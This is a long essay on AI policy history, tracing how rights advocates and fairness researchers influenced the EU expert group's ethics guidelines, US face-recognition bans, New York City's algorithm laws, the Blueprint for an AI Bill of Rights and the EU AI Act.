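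The other objection came from a think tank that wanted fewer constraints on AI. The Center for Data Innovation's *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* called the long-term concerns "closer to science fiction than science" and asked the group to exclude them. It quoted the head of a robotics company, who compared the chance of a scientist building Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, to that of someone accidentally building a space station from Lego. If the concerns stayed in, the think tank wanted a matching section on unforeseeable long-term benefits.

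The Center for Data Innovation also objected to most of the draft's warnings about existing AI. It argued that people could not practically consent to many uses of face recognition in public places, that the draft was too hostile to government scoring, and that requirements for transparency and explanation would hold back useful systems. The Center and its affiliate, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, are both think tanks, so the submission is only indirect evidence of what companies wanted. But it shows that someone could oppose the passage on AGI without wanting more attention for present harms.

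The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, did not mention section 5.5 in its comments, which dealt with biased models, the right to challenge a decision, and the institutions around an AI system. It pointed out that even a well-designed system is untrustworthy if it carries out the decisions of an untrustworthy institution. The omission is consistent with indifference to catastrophic risk, but the group may also have had limited time and kept to the subjects it knew.

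The silence of CSER, the catastrophic-risk centre at Cambridge, is more surprising. Its researchers Shahar Avin and Belfield, in *Response to the European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, did not mention AGI, although the AI HLEG had specifically asked for views on it. They praised the draft for treating robustness and safety as separate requirements, comparing an AI system to a bridge that has to be both reliable and safe for the people who use it. Most of their proposals came from the 2018 report on malicious use of AI:

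- mathematical proofs that a system will work as intended;
- "red teams" of security experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses;
- risk assessments before researchers publish sensitive results;
- protection for whistleblowers;
- possible monitoring of the hardware, talent, code and data that go into AI.

Several of these measures would also help against more advanced AI. Monitoring computer hardware, for example, could reveal who was training a very powerful system. Avin and Belfield may have expected these proposals to have more influence than a defence of section 5.5. They also criticised portraying AI as leading to either a "robot apocalypse" or a boom brought by automation, and suggested describing it as a technology with both good and bad uses. They gave no reason for leaving AGI out, so it is unclear whether they did so for tactical reasons or were simply responding to the draft's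 request for further methods.

These four submissions are a tiny part of the total, and other commenters defended including AGI. But the group had little reason to think that Europe's civil-liberties organisations would object to removing the section.

### From a section to a footnote

The AI HLEG published the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. By then it had changed a good deal besides section 5.5:

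| Subject | December 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | Five | Four, without beneficence |
| Requirements for AI systems | Ten | Seven |
| Critical concerns | At the end of the first chapter | In the last section, next to examples of AI's benefits |
| AGI, artificial consciousness and moral agents | A subsection with reasons for concern | A footnote recording disagreement |

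According to the footnote, some people thought these technologies, along with superintelligence, could be examples of long-term risks, but many others considered this unrealistic. The final text kept a short, general paragraph about long-term concerns and recommended regular assessments of them, so Klöver and Fanta overstated the change when they wrote that the section had "disappeared completely". But the main text no longer named any of the three dangers, and the explanation of how a self-improving system might lose its original values was gone.

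This compromise matches Smuha's account of the discussions. Most members accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but they disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents belonged among those risks. They discussed this subject more than any other and argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting.

Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in the document. If true, this is strong evidence of ethicists' influence, since losing two well-known members shortly before publication would have embarrassed both the group and the Commission.

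The report has weaknesses, however. Klöver and Fanta do not say who told them about the threat, and they quote at length from Metzinger, who had lost the argument. They note that the head of a trade association declined to comment on a separate accusation, but they include no response from Dignum or Floridi. They explain the pair's reasons only by saying that the section "went too far" for some members.

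Dignum and Floridi had recently co-authored *AI4People*, which expressed some caution about advanced AI. They may have objected to naming AGI and artificial consciousness in an official document, or to how the draft described them, rather than to any mention of long-term risk. The final wording would have satisfied either objection.

Olle Häggström, who wrote about the troubled relations between the two communities, disclosed in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he and Metzinger had worked together, without success, on text for the guidelines late in the process. He shared Metzinger's disappointment with the result. His account confirms that supporters of the section tried to save something and failed, but Häggström did not say who had stopped them.

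### The red lines that rights advocates lost

Metzinger lost a second argument in the same group. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out whatever the benefits. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

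Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry representatives had pushed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. Pachl gave a similar account and said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, had made sure it was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Digitaleurope is a trade association whose members include Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft.

The retreat happened in stages. The December public draft already listed all four subjects as "critical concerns", a much weaker label. For scoring in limited areas such as schools or driving licences, it called mainly for a transparent procedure and, ideally, a chance to opt out. Elsewhere, it still contained a flat statement that governments should never subject citizens to systematic scoring, and the Center for Data Innovation wanted that statement changed. The following March, Metzinger reported in his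 slides for the European Parliament that no non-negotiable red lines were left.

The final guidelines kept one general limit. If a conflict between principles had no ethically acceptable solution, nobody should develop or use the system in that form, and some rights, such as human dignity, could not be traded against anything else. In practice, this left the decision to the organisation that wanted to use the system, whereas a red line would have ruled out the use in advance. Access Now, whose representative Fanny Hidvégi was a member of the AI HLEG, responded by urging the Commission to set red lines itself.

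The people most worried about face recognition and citizen scoring also lost their main demand, so it is hard to describe the revision as a victory for those focused on present harms over those focused on catastrophic risk. The AI ethics and fairness community could not protect its own strongest proposals, which suggests that it did not control the text.

The consensus rule helps to explain both outcomes, because it made strong statements easy to block. Companies could object to banning a product they hoped to sell, and sceptics could object to mentioning a danger they did not believe in. In both cases, the final wording was weak enough for everyone to sign.

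The guidelines still gave present harms more prominence than long-term risk. The main text kept citizen scoring and the tracking of individuals as named concerns, and the seven requirements included fairness and privacy. AGI appeared only in a footnote that cast doubt on it.

### Ethicists, industry or general scepticism?

Metzinger mostly blamed business for the guidelines' failings. In an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the text "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complained that it ignored long-term risks. He accused companies of "ethics washing", by which he meant staging ethical debates to delay or prevent binding laws. He still considered the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

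He repeated the accusation in an interview with Forschung & Lehre, *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), saying that business representatives above all had stifled more serious ethical approaches in the group. But his examples were university posts in applied ethics and limits on autonomous weapons, not AGI.

Companies had a motive for opposing section 5.5, since talk of uncontrollable machines could frighten customers and encourage regulation. Pachl also reported that industry members wanted to play down the risks of AI in general. But the specific accusations against industry are about the red lines and the document's tone. Nobody in these accounts names a company or trade association that demanded the removal of AGI, whereas Klöver and Fanta name two academics.

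Smuha found that on the most controversial subjects, including AGI, the dividing lines between members "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups", which suggests that the dispute was not simply between industry and ethicists. As the Commission's coordinator, she had some reason to present the process as fair, and she was writing a few months after it ended. But Klöver and Fanta's report supports her on this point, because Metzinger, Dignum and Floridi were all academics who worked on ethics, and they were on opposite sides.

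Most likely, sceptics from several backgrounds wanted AGI removed, and some ethicists were among the most insistent. If Dignum and Floridi did threaten to withdraw, the threat probably strengthened the sceptics' position but may not have been decisive. The footnote shows that many people considered these dangers unrealistic, and the group had flagged the section as highly controversial before the public consultation. Under a consensus rule, a passage with so much opposition would probably not have survived intact.

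A published draft contained the warning and the final version reduced it to a footnote, which is enough to show removal. There is also reasonable, though not conclusive, evidence that members of the AI ethics and fairness community took part. Showing that concern about present harms displaced the warning would also require evidence that they opposed the section because it drew attention away from biased or intrusive systems. AlgorithmWatch's worry about practical relevance is close to that argument, but AlgorithmWatch had no vote in the group. The objection recorded inside the group was that the dangers were unrealistic, which a sceptic could believe without caring about present harms.

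### Would keeping the section have changed policy?

Section 5.5 recommended only that people keep long-term risks in mind and fund research on them. The guidelines were also not legally binding, so keeping the section would not have required any company to do anything differently.

A place on the list still had some value. In its June 2019 policy recommendations, the AI HLEG asked European institutions to explore binding rules for the critical concerns in the guidelines. That request could support rules on face recognition and citizen scoring, which the guidelines discussed directly. An official who wanted to propose rules for AGI would have had to start from a footnote noting that many experts considered it unrealistic. The guidelines' categories later carried over into the EU's AI Act, so an omission in 2019 could have lasting effects.

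On the other hand, the Commission felt free to ignore the group. After the Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained about this in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. The group had recommended 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university, but the White Paper left them out. It also omitted autonomous weapons, even though the European Parliament had voted by 566 to 47 for a resolution seeking a ban. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". A speculative paragraph about AGI would probably not have influenced a Commission that could disregard a detailed proposal from its own experts and a large parliamentary majority.

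The outcome also depended on the constraints on the AI HLEG, which had nine months, 52 members and a rule that gave each faction something close to a veto. The British government faced none of these constraints when it wrote its National AI Strategy in 2021, and it included the long-term risk of AGI, which the European experts had been unable to agree on.

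## How did the community change policy in the United States?

Rights advocates and ethicists in the United States had no single group to join like the European Commission's expert group, where their counterparts had seats but still lost their strongest proposals. The Americans testified to Congress, lobbied city councils in coalitions, wrote model laws for legislators to copy and, from 2021, took jobs in the federal government. Several cities banned their police from using face recognition, and New York City ordered audits of hiring software. But Congress passed none of the main bills, and the White House's most ambitious document had no legal force.

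The community's influence is easiest to show in a law's wording, because anyone can compare the texts. Its influence on the decision to pass a law is harder to show, since legislators usually had other reasons to act. Even a law that researchers helped write may change little in practice.

### Face recognition before Congress

On 22 May 2019 the House Committee on Oversight and Reform held a hearing on face recognition and civil rights. Joy Buolamwini spoke first. The other four witnesses were a Georgetown University privacy researcher, an ACLU lawyer, a law professor and a former president of a Black police executives' association. According to the transcript, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), Buolamwini told members about the racial and gender bias she had found in face-analysis products, including Amazon's. She asked Congress, at a minimum, to suspend police use of face recognition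 and to make federal agencies disclose how they used it.

Her own studies had not tested face recognition itself, but she described a Brown University student who received death threats after being wrongly identified as a suspect in that year's Easter bombings in Sri Lanka.

The committee's Democratic staff had used the community's research in their briefing memo, *Hearing on "Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)"* (2019), which cited Buolamwini for its definition of the technology and a Georgetown study for the claim that police could search photographs of half of all American adults. But most of the memo was about constitutional law, especially Supreme Court rulings on GPS trackers and mobile-phone records. The committee had also heard in March 2017, almost a year before Buolamwini and Gebru presented *Gender Shades*, that the technology misidentified women and minorities more often.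 Buolamwini therefore brought stronger evidence and a specific remedy to a problem the committee already knew about.

Members had their own reasons for concern. The chairman, Elijah Cummings, said Baltimore police had used face recognition to find and arrest people protesting over the death of Freddie Gray in 2015. Cummings had walked with the protesters and thought the police had probably scanned him too. Jim Jordan, the senior Republican, worried about government surveillance of political rallies and compared the technology to George Orwell's *1984*. The two parties shared a concern about surveillance rather than fairness, since Jordan's opening remarks did not mention racial bias.

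The House Committee on Oversight and Reform held two more hearings. At the third, in January 2020, its new chairwoman, Carolyn Maloney, concluded that face recognition was "just not ready for primetime", according to the committee's record. That June, some members of Congress introduced a bill for a federal moratorium, but it did not pass.

### How San Francisco came to ban it

On 14 May 2019, eight days before the first hearing, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to make the city the first in the United States to ban its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition. ACLU attorney Matt Cagle helped draft the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019).

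The wording of San Francisco's ordinance shows the ACLU's influence. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Sample Ordinance* (2017) called it "essential to have an informed public debate as early as possible" about surveillance technology. The same words open the findings of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 107-19* (2019), and several of the other findings are close copies. The sample listed face recognition as only one of many technologies, from licence-plate readers to X-ray vans, that a city department could use only with the council's approval.

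San Francisco adopted that approval process and added a ban on face recognition. Departments could not "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information obtained from it. The supervisors reasoned that its danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits" and that it would "exacerbate racial injustice". They cited no error rates, and the ban would apply even to a system that made no mistakes. Their position was closer to that of the community's human-rights lawyers than to that of its technical researchers, who had mostly tried to measure and reduce errors.

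Research played a part in the campaign for San Francisco's ban on facial recognition software. A coalition of 25 privacy, civil-rights and justice groups wrote to the city's supervisors in April 2019. At a committee meeting that month, many of the groups cited audits that had found higher error rates for women and people of colour, as VentureBeat's *San Francisco first in nation to ban facial recognition software* (2019) reported.

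But the Los Angeles Times traced San Francisco's rethink to a licence-plate reader that had mistaken Denise Green's car for a stolen one. Six officers had forced her to her knees at gunpoint, and the city paid $500,000 to settle the resulting lawsuits. Six other places in Northern California had also recently tightened their rules on surveillance equipment. So San Francisco would probably have passed some kind of surveillance law without any research on face recognition, and the community's clearest contribution was the outright ban on that technology.

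The ACLU then offered San Francisco's law to other cities as a model. ACLU of Northern California's *Model Legislation for a Ban on Facial Recognition* and a national model bill from the ACLU (2020) both reused the law's sentence about racial injustice. The Californian version went further than San Francisco's law by barring courts and agencies from using evidence that officials had obtained by violating the ban.

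### What the 2020 protests added

A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, and protests against police racism spread across the country. On 8 June, IBM told Congress that it no longer sold general-purpose face recognition. Two days later, Amazon suspended police use of its product, Rekognition, for a year, and it later extended the suspension indefinitely. On 11 June, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it.

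Buolamwini had published error rates for IBM and Microsoft in 2018 and for Amazon in January 2019, and Amazon had disputed the findings. None of the three companies had announced a general halt to police sales in response, so the protests best explain the timing. The protests explain less well why the companies withdrew a product that researchers and the ACLU had criticised for two years, when they could have responded with donations or statements, as many others did. The withdrawals had limited practical effect because police could still buy face recognition from specialist firms such as Clearview AI.

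The protests cannot have caused the earliest city bans, because San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed theirs in 2019. The New Orleans ban, passed in December 2020, had several overlapping causes. CPO Magazine connects it to the protests, but The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020) reported that the council had been putting off a vote for a year. The council passed the ordinance a month after The Lens revealed that police had been using face recognition despite years of denials.

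About 18 cities had banned police use of facial recognition by the end of 2020 and five more followed in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. None did so in 2022 or 2023. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributed the change to rising crime and more lobbying by developers. The evidence of bias remained, but it was not enough to keep the bans spreading once the politics of policing had changed. In Kingdon's terms, the protests opened a policy window when the ACLU had a solution ready, and fear of crime later helped to close that window.

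### What is left of the bans

San Francisco's ban on city departments using face recognition is still law, but it now has more exceptions. The San Francisco Administrative Code now lets departments own devices with built-in face recognition, such as phones, if they do not use that function. In March 2024, 54% of voters approved Proposition E, a measure to expand police powers. Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E* describes it as allowing face-recognition cameras without the Board of Supervisors' approval, but the amended code still forbids departments to use face recognition.

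Proposition E weakened the approval process that the city had taken from the ACLU's sample. Police may now use a new surveillance technology for a year before they ask for approval, and may then keep using it unless the supervisors vote to stop them. In October 2024, for example, police began testing GPS tags that they can fire at vehicles, and the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 50-26* (2026) approved the policy for the tags in April 2026.

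Enforcement of the ban is also in dispute. A Washington Post investigation reported that San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies to run at least five face searches for them, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. The privacy group Secure Justice is suing the city for violating the ban, its director told the local news site 48 Hills in *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026).

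Some other cities had left similar gaps in their laws, so a ban on buying face recognition software could still leave police free to use someone else's. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) reported that police in Madison, Wisconsin, said they could still use face recognition that businesses provided.

New Orleans retreated further in July 2022, when its council voted 4–2 to let police request face searches when investigating violent crime, according to Police Magazine (2022). The sponsor of a proposal to loosen the rules further withdrew it in August 2025, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). But the city's police were still using live face recognition in violation of the remaining rules, according to the ACLU's Stanley (2026) in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite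 City Law*.

Virginia repealed its ban on local police use of face recognition after a year, and California let a temporary ban expire at the end of 2022. Yet EPIC's *Project Dystopia* lists Virginia among six states that bar indiscriminate live face recognition, along with Maryland, Montana, Utah, Maine and Vermont. Local opposition can still succeed. In February 2026, Milwaukee's police chief stopped all use of the technology after residents objected at a public meeting. The department still considered it useful for finding violent criminals but said that "public trust is far more valuable", according to WUWM's *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (2026).

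### New York's task force on automated decisions

New York City tried to regulate a much wider range of software. James Vacca, the council member who proposed the law in 2017, said ProPublica's COMPAS investigation inspired him. His statement is unusually direct evidence that research on present harms led to an official act.

Vacca's first draft would have made city agencies publish the source code of their automated decision systems. The mayor's administration objected that this would cause problems with its software vendors. The council dropped the requirement and created a task force instead, as Greyerbiehl (2019) recounts in *Automated Decision System Task Force*. The bill passed in December 2017 and became law the next month without the mayor's signature. Under the law, the task force was to recommend how people could get an explanation of a decision about them and how the city could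 detect bias.

The task force's members included Solon Barocas, who had co-organised the first fairness workshop; Meredith Whittaker of AI Now; and Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University. But the city controlled the information they needed. In April 2019, about a year after the task force began, city officials told the council that they could not name any system for the task force to study in detail, according to a news report carried by TechYes. Some members publicly accused the city of withholding information.

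The task force also could not settle what it was supposed to study. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) quotes the law's definition, which covered "computerized implementations of algorithms" that make decisions or help people make them. Read literally, that could include a spreadsheet. The final report, in November 2019, did not resolve the question, according to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*.

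AI Now and other groups prepared their own account of the process, *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, ed., 2019). They listed automated systems that city agencies were already using, which the city had failed to do for its own task force, and proposed audits of each agency's systems. The mayor instead created the post of algorithms officer. Rashida Richardson, then AI Now's director of policy research, told CityLab that this was an effort "to seem like they did something" (*New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn*, 2019). Human Rights Watch's *Auditing Algorithms New York City* (2019) objected that police investigative tools were exempt from the new oversight. One such tool was Patternizr, which the police had built to find patterns in crimes.

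The community helped get the law passed and had members on the task force, but it changed little about how agencies worked. In 2022, the council passed a more modest measure requiring agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use.

### Audits of hiring software

In November 2021 the New York City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which covers software that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has recently checked it for bias. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they are using the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

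The main calculation in an audit is an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most successful group. If a tool recommends 40% of white applicants and 28% of Black applicants for interviews, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 28 ÷ 40, or 0.7. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. New York's law requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

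The central measure in the city's rules is older than the AI ethics and fairness community. The rules also require ratios for combinations of sex and race, such as Hispanic women. *Gender Shades* had made this kind of comparison well known, though the resemblance doesn't prove the rule-writers took the idea from it. The requirement for independent audits is closer to what the community had been asking for since 2016.

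Members of the community tried to influence the details after the law had passed. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* commented on the department's second draft of the rules. The department nevertheless adopted a narrow definition of the tools covered by the law. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the law applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test, so a company whose recruiters weigh an interview more heavily than a software score can conclude that it needs no audit.

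This discretion made the law very hard to enforce. For *Null Compliance*, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer with no published audit might not use such software or might have decided that the law did not apply.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's auditors called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The law remains in force. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

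### A federal bill that never passed

The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have applied a related idea nationwide. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced it in April 2019. It would have required large companies to assess important automated systems for accuracy, bias, privacy and security, and to fix the problems they found. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have written the detailed rules.

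AI Now had proposed "algorithmic impact assessments" for public agencies a year earlier, and the bill extended a similar requirement to companies. Its supporters included Data for Black Lives, a group of activists and scientists, and the Georgetown privacy centre whose researcher testified to Congress that May. The community probably influenced the bill's content, but it did not invent impact assessments. American agencies had written environmental impact statements since 1970, and European data-protection law already required assessments of risky data processing.

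The sponsors introduced a longer version in February 2022. It defined "critical decisions" by subject, including jobs, housing, credit, education and health care. Companies would have had to send summaries of their assessments to the FTC. This would have addressed one weakness of New York's law, which left the regulator to search companies' websites. The FTC would also have published some of the information in a searchable register and gained 75 staff.

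Neither version reached a vote. The Center for Data Innovation, which had also opposed much of the European draft guidelines, objected that the 2019 bill held algorithms to a higher standard than human decision-makers. Impact assessments got further in the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have required large companies to assess their algorithms for harm. A House committee approved that bill by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it. Wyden and Clarke reintroduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2023 and 2025, but Congress has not passed it.

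### The Blueprint and the researchers who wrote it

The community had its most direct access to federal policy after Joe Biden became president in January 2021. Biden appointed Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had studied race, science and medicine, to a senior post in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Nelson led the work on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the office published on 4 October 2022.

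Two computer scientists from fairness research, Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University and Sorelle Friedler of Haverford College, helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in 2022. They had co-written a 2015 paper that turned the legal idea of disparate impact, meaning a rule that disadvantages one group even if nobody intends it, into a test for algorithms. Friedler had also co-edited the proceedings of the first FAT* conference, which included *Gender Shades*. Rashida Richardson joined the same White House office in 2021, less than two years after criticising New York City's task force on automated decision systems.

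Others went to the FTC, where Whittaker and two AI Now colleagues, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, advised its chair, Lina Khan. In these jobs, people who had previously sent recommendations to officials could write official documents themselves.

The Blueprint set out five principles for automated systems that could affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services:

- systems should be safe and effective, with testing before use and monitoring afterwards;
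- they should not discriminate, and designers should check them for unequal effects;
- people should have control over their data and protection from abusive surveillance;
- people should know when a system is being used and why it reached a decision about them;
- where appropriate, people should be able to opt out and reach a human who can fix mistakes.

These principles closely match the research and campaigns of the previous eight years. The demand for explanations, for instance, would have helped the Florida defendants who could not find out how COMPAS had scored them. Because its members wrote the principles, the community's influence on the wording is clearer here than in the other three cases.

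The community's influence on the decision to publish is less certain. In its 2016 report, the White House had already asked federal agencies to check AI for fairness, and Biden had made racial equity a government-wide priority on his first day in office. An administration with those aims might have published something similar with different staff. The researchers' power also depended on Biden winning the election and choosing to appoint them.

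The 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights described itself as "non-binding" and not US government policy, so companies did not have to follow it and no one could sue under it. It had more effect a year later, when Biden cited it in an executive order on AI. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to test AI that affected people's rights, look for discrimination and give people a way to appeal. Agencies generally had to stop using any system that did not meet these requirements by that December.

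Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the Blueprint disappeared from the White House website. It had never been binding, so it didn't need to be repealed. That April, the budget office replaced its instructions to agencies. The new version dropped the civil-rights framing and the separate duty to find and reduce algorithmic discrimination, but kept some of the procedures that framing had helped to produce: testing, impact assessments, human oversight and appeals for "high-impact" AI.

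### States continue without Washington

State legislators have since put parts of the Blueprint's approach into binding law. Since 1 January 2026, employers in Illinois have had to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and may not use it in ways that discriminate, according to the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026). These duties correspond to two of the Blueprint's five principles. Colorado passed a broader law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but postponed it the following year.

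The Trump administration opposes many such laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and criticised Colorado's by name.

The similarity between the Blueprint and the state laws doesn't show that one led to the other. Illinois added its AI rules to a human-rights statute that had banned job discrimination for decades. It had also regulated AI analysis of video interviews since 2020, more than two years before the White House published the Blueprint.

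## How did the community change European law and international standards?

The European Union turned its ethics principles into binding law, which the United States never did at federal level. The AI HLEG's 2019 guidelines informed a White Paper in 2020 and then the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. Rights groups secured several bans, but not the one they had campaigned for hardest.

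The Act is also a good test of whether attention to present harms displaced attention to catastrophic risk. Its first draft classified AI by use and had no category for general-purpose models, the technology that most worried the catastrophic-risk community.

### From seven requirements to a draft law

The AI HLEG had chosen seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Ursula von der Leyen, who became Commission president in December 2019, had promised legislation on the ethics of AI within her first 100 days. The Commission instead published a consultation paper, the White Paper of February 2020.

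The White Paper proposed binding rules only for "high-risk" AI, which usually meant a risky use in a risky sector. Software that helped diagnose patients might qualify, but a hospital's appointment system normally would not. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces) would always count as high-risk. A leaked draft had included a possible ban on face recognition in public places for three to five years, but the published version only called for a debate.

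The 2021 proposal had four levels of risk. It banned four practices: harmful manipulation, exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police in public places. The last ban had broad exceptions. The proposal therefore restored narrower versions of two of Thomas Metzinger's lost "red lines", on citizen scoring and biometric identification.

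The tier below the bans covered high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and justice. Software that checks benefit claims, as in the Dutch scandal, came under essential services. The rules required labels for chatbots and deepfakes and added no new duties for most other AI.

The Commission wrote that it had derived the rules for high-risk systems from the AI HLEG's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. Three of the requirements show how much survived:

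| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Provision in the 2021 proposal | What the provision left out |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people must be able to understand a system's limits, override it and stop it | A right to have a person review the decision |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: training data must be relevant, representative, complete and free of errors, and developers must check it for bias | Accessible design and consulting the people affected, both of which became voluntary |
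| Transparency | Article 13: developers must give clear instructions to the organisation using the system | An explanation for the person whom a decision affects |

In each case, a broad principle became a duty that an engineer could carry out and an inspector could check, but the people it was meant to protect gained fewer rights than the guidelines had suggested. This was partly because the Commission modelled the Act on decades-old European product-safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a toy or a lift is safe before selling it. The AI ethics and fairness community had helped to supply the list of topics, but the legal method came from that older law.

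### What companies and NGOs wanted

The Commission's consultation on the White Paper drew 1,216 responses between February and June 2020. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 of them, leaving out private citizens, organisations based outside the EU and anyone who had not identified themselves. The Commission had asked respondents to rate six concerns about AI and six possible legal requirements from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The researchers then estimated an average for each type of respondent:

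| Respondent | Responses | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Universities and research institutes | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer groups | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than NGOs and wanted laxer rules, and the gap was wider in countries with a strong commercial AI sector. The French aerospace company Thales complained that the consultation emphasized concerns more than opportunities. But even businesses rated the proposed requirements above 4 on average. The community therefore did not have to overcome united opposition from industry to get these requirements into law, although companies may have found it easier to endorse "human oversight" in a questionnaire than to accept a detailed duty later.

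The questionnaire limited what officials could learn. The six concerns it listed were safety, fundamental rights, discrimination, unexplained actions, difficulty getting compensation, and inaccuracy. As in the reviews of ethics guidelines, "safety" could mean a faulty product or loss of control over advanced AI. FLI also sent written feedback.

### The demands of November 2021

On 30 November 2021, rights groups published *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), their joint response to the Commission's proposal. Ten organisations drafted it, including EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and the European Disability Forum. It reports 114 supporters, while EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) reports 120.

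The coalition wanted many more bans, covering emotion recognition, software that predicts crime, and the profiling of migrants in ways that restrict the right to asylum. It also wanted the law to place duties on organisations that use AI, because a developer can't foresee every harm. A police force or employer would have to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before using it, and record each use in a public database. People affected would be able to demand an explanation and go to court.

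Some of the coalition's complaints concerned the law's structure. The Commission could add new high-risk systems, but only within the eight existing areas, and it had no simple way to add new bans. The coalition called this "dysfunctional" and asked for lists that officials could update as technology developed. None of its nine demands dealt with general-purpose models, but a more flexible law would also have made it easier to add a danger that nobody had listed in 2021, so on this point the coalition's interests matched those of the catastrophic-risk community.

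EDRi and its allies launched Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against face recognition, in 2020. In February 2021, they began a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that the Commission must answer if a million people sign it. The petition fell far short of that number, but the campaigners had more success with EU institutions. In June 2021, the EU's data-protection authorities called for a general ban on recognising people automatically in public places. That October, the European Parliament voted by 377 to 248 for a non-binding resolution that opposed police use of the technology in such places.

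### What rights groups won and lost

By the end of 2022, only the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, had agreed on its position on the Act. The final law went further in several places because Parliament pressed for more bans in 2023.

| Demand in November 2021 | Council position, December 2022 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban biometric identification in public, live or from recordings, by anyone | Ban on live use by police only, with exceptions | Much the same; police use on recordings is high-risk and needs authorisation |
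| Extend the ban on social scoring to companies | Accepted | Accepted |
| Ban emotion recognition | No ban | Ban in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Ban crime prediction about individuals | No ban | Ban if the prediction rests only on profiling or personality traits |
| Make every user of high-risk AI assess its effect on rights | No such duty | Duty for public bodies and some companies |
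| Give people a right to an explanation | No such right | Right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions |
| Ban migration profiling that restricts the right to asylum | No ban | No ban |

The Council also exempted national security from the law. In December 2022, 163 organisations called for better protection of migrants (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2022), but they gained little.

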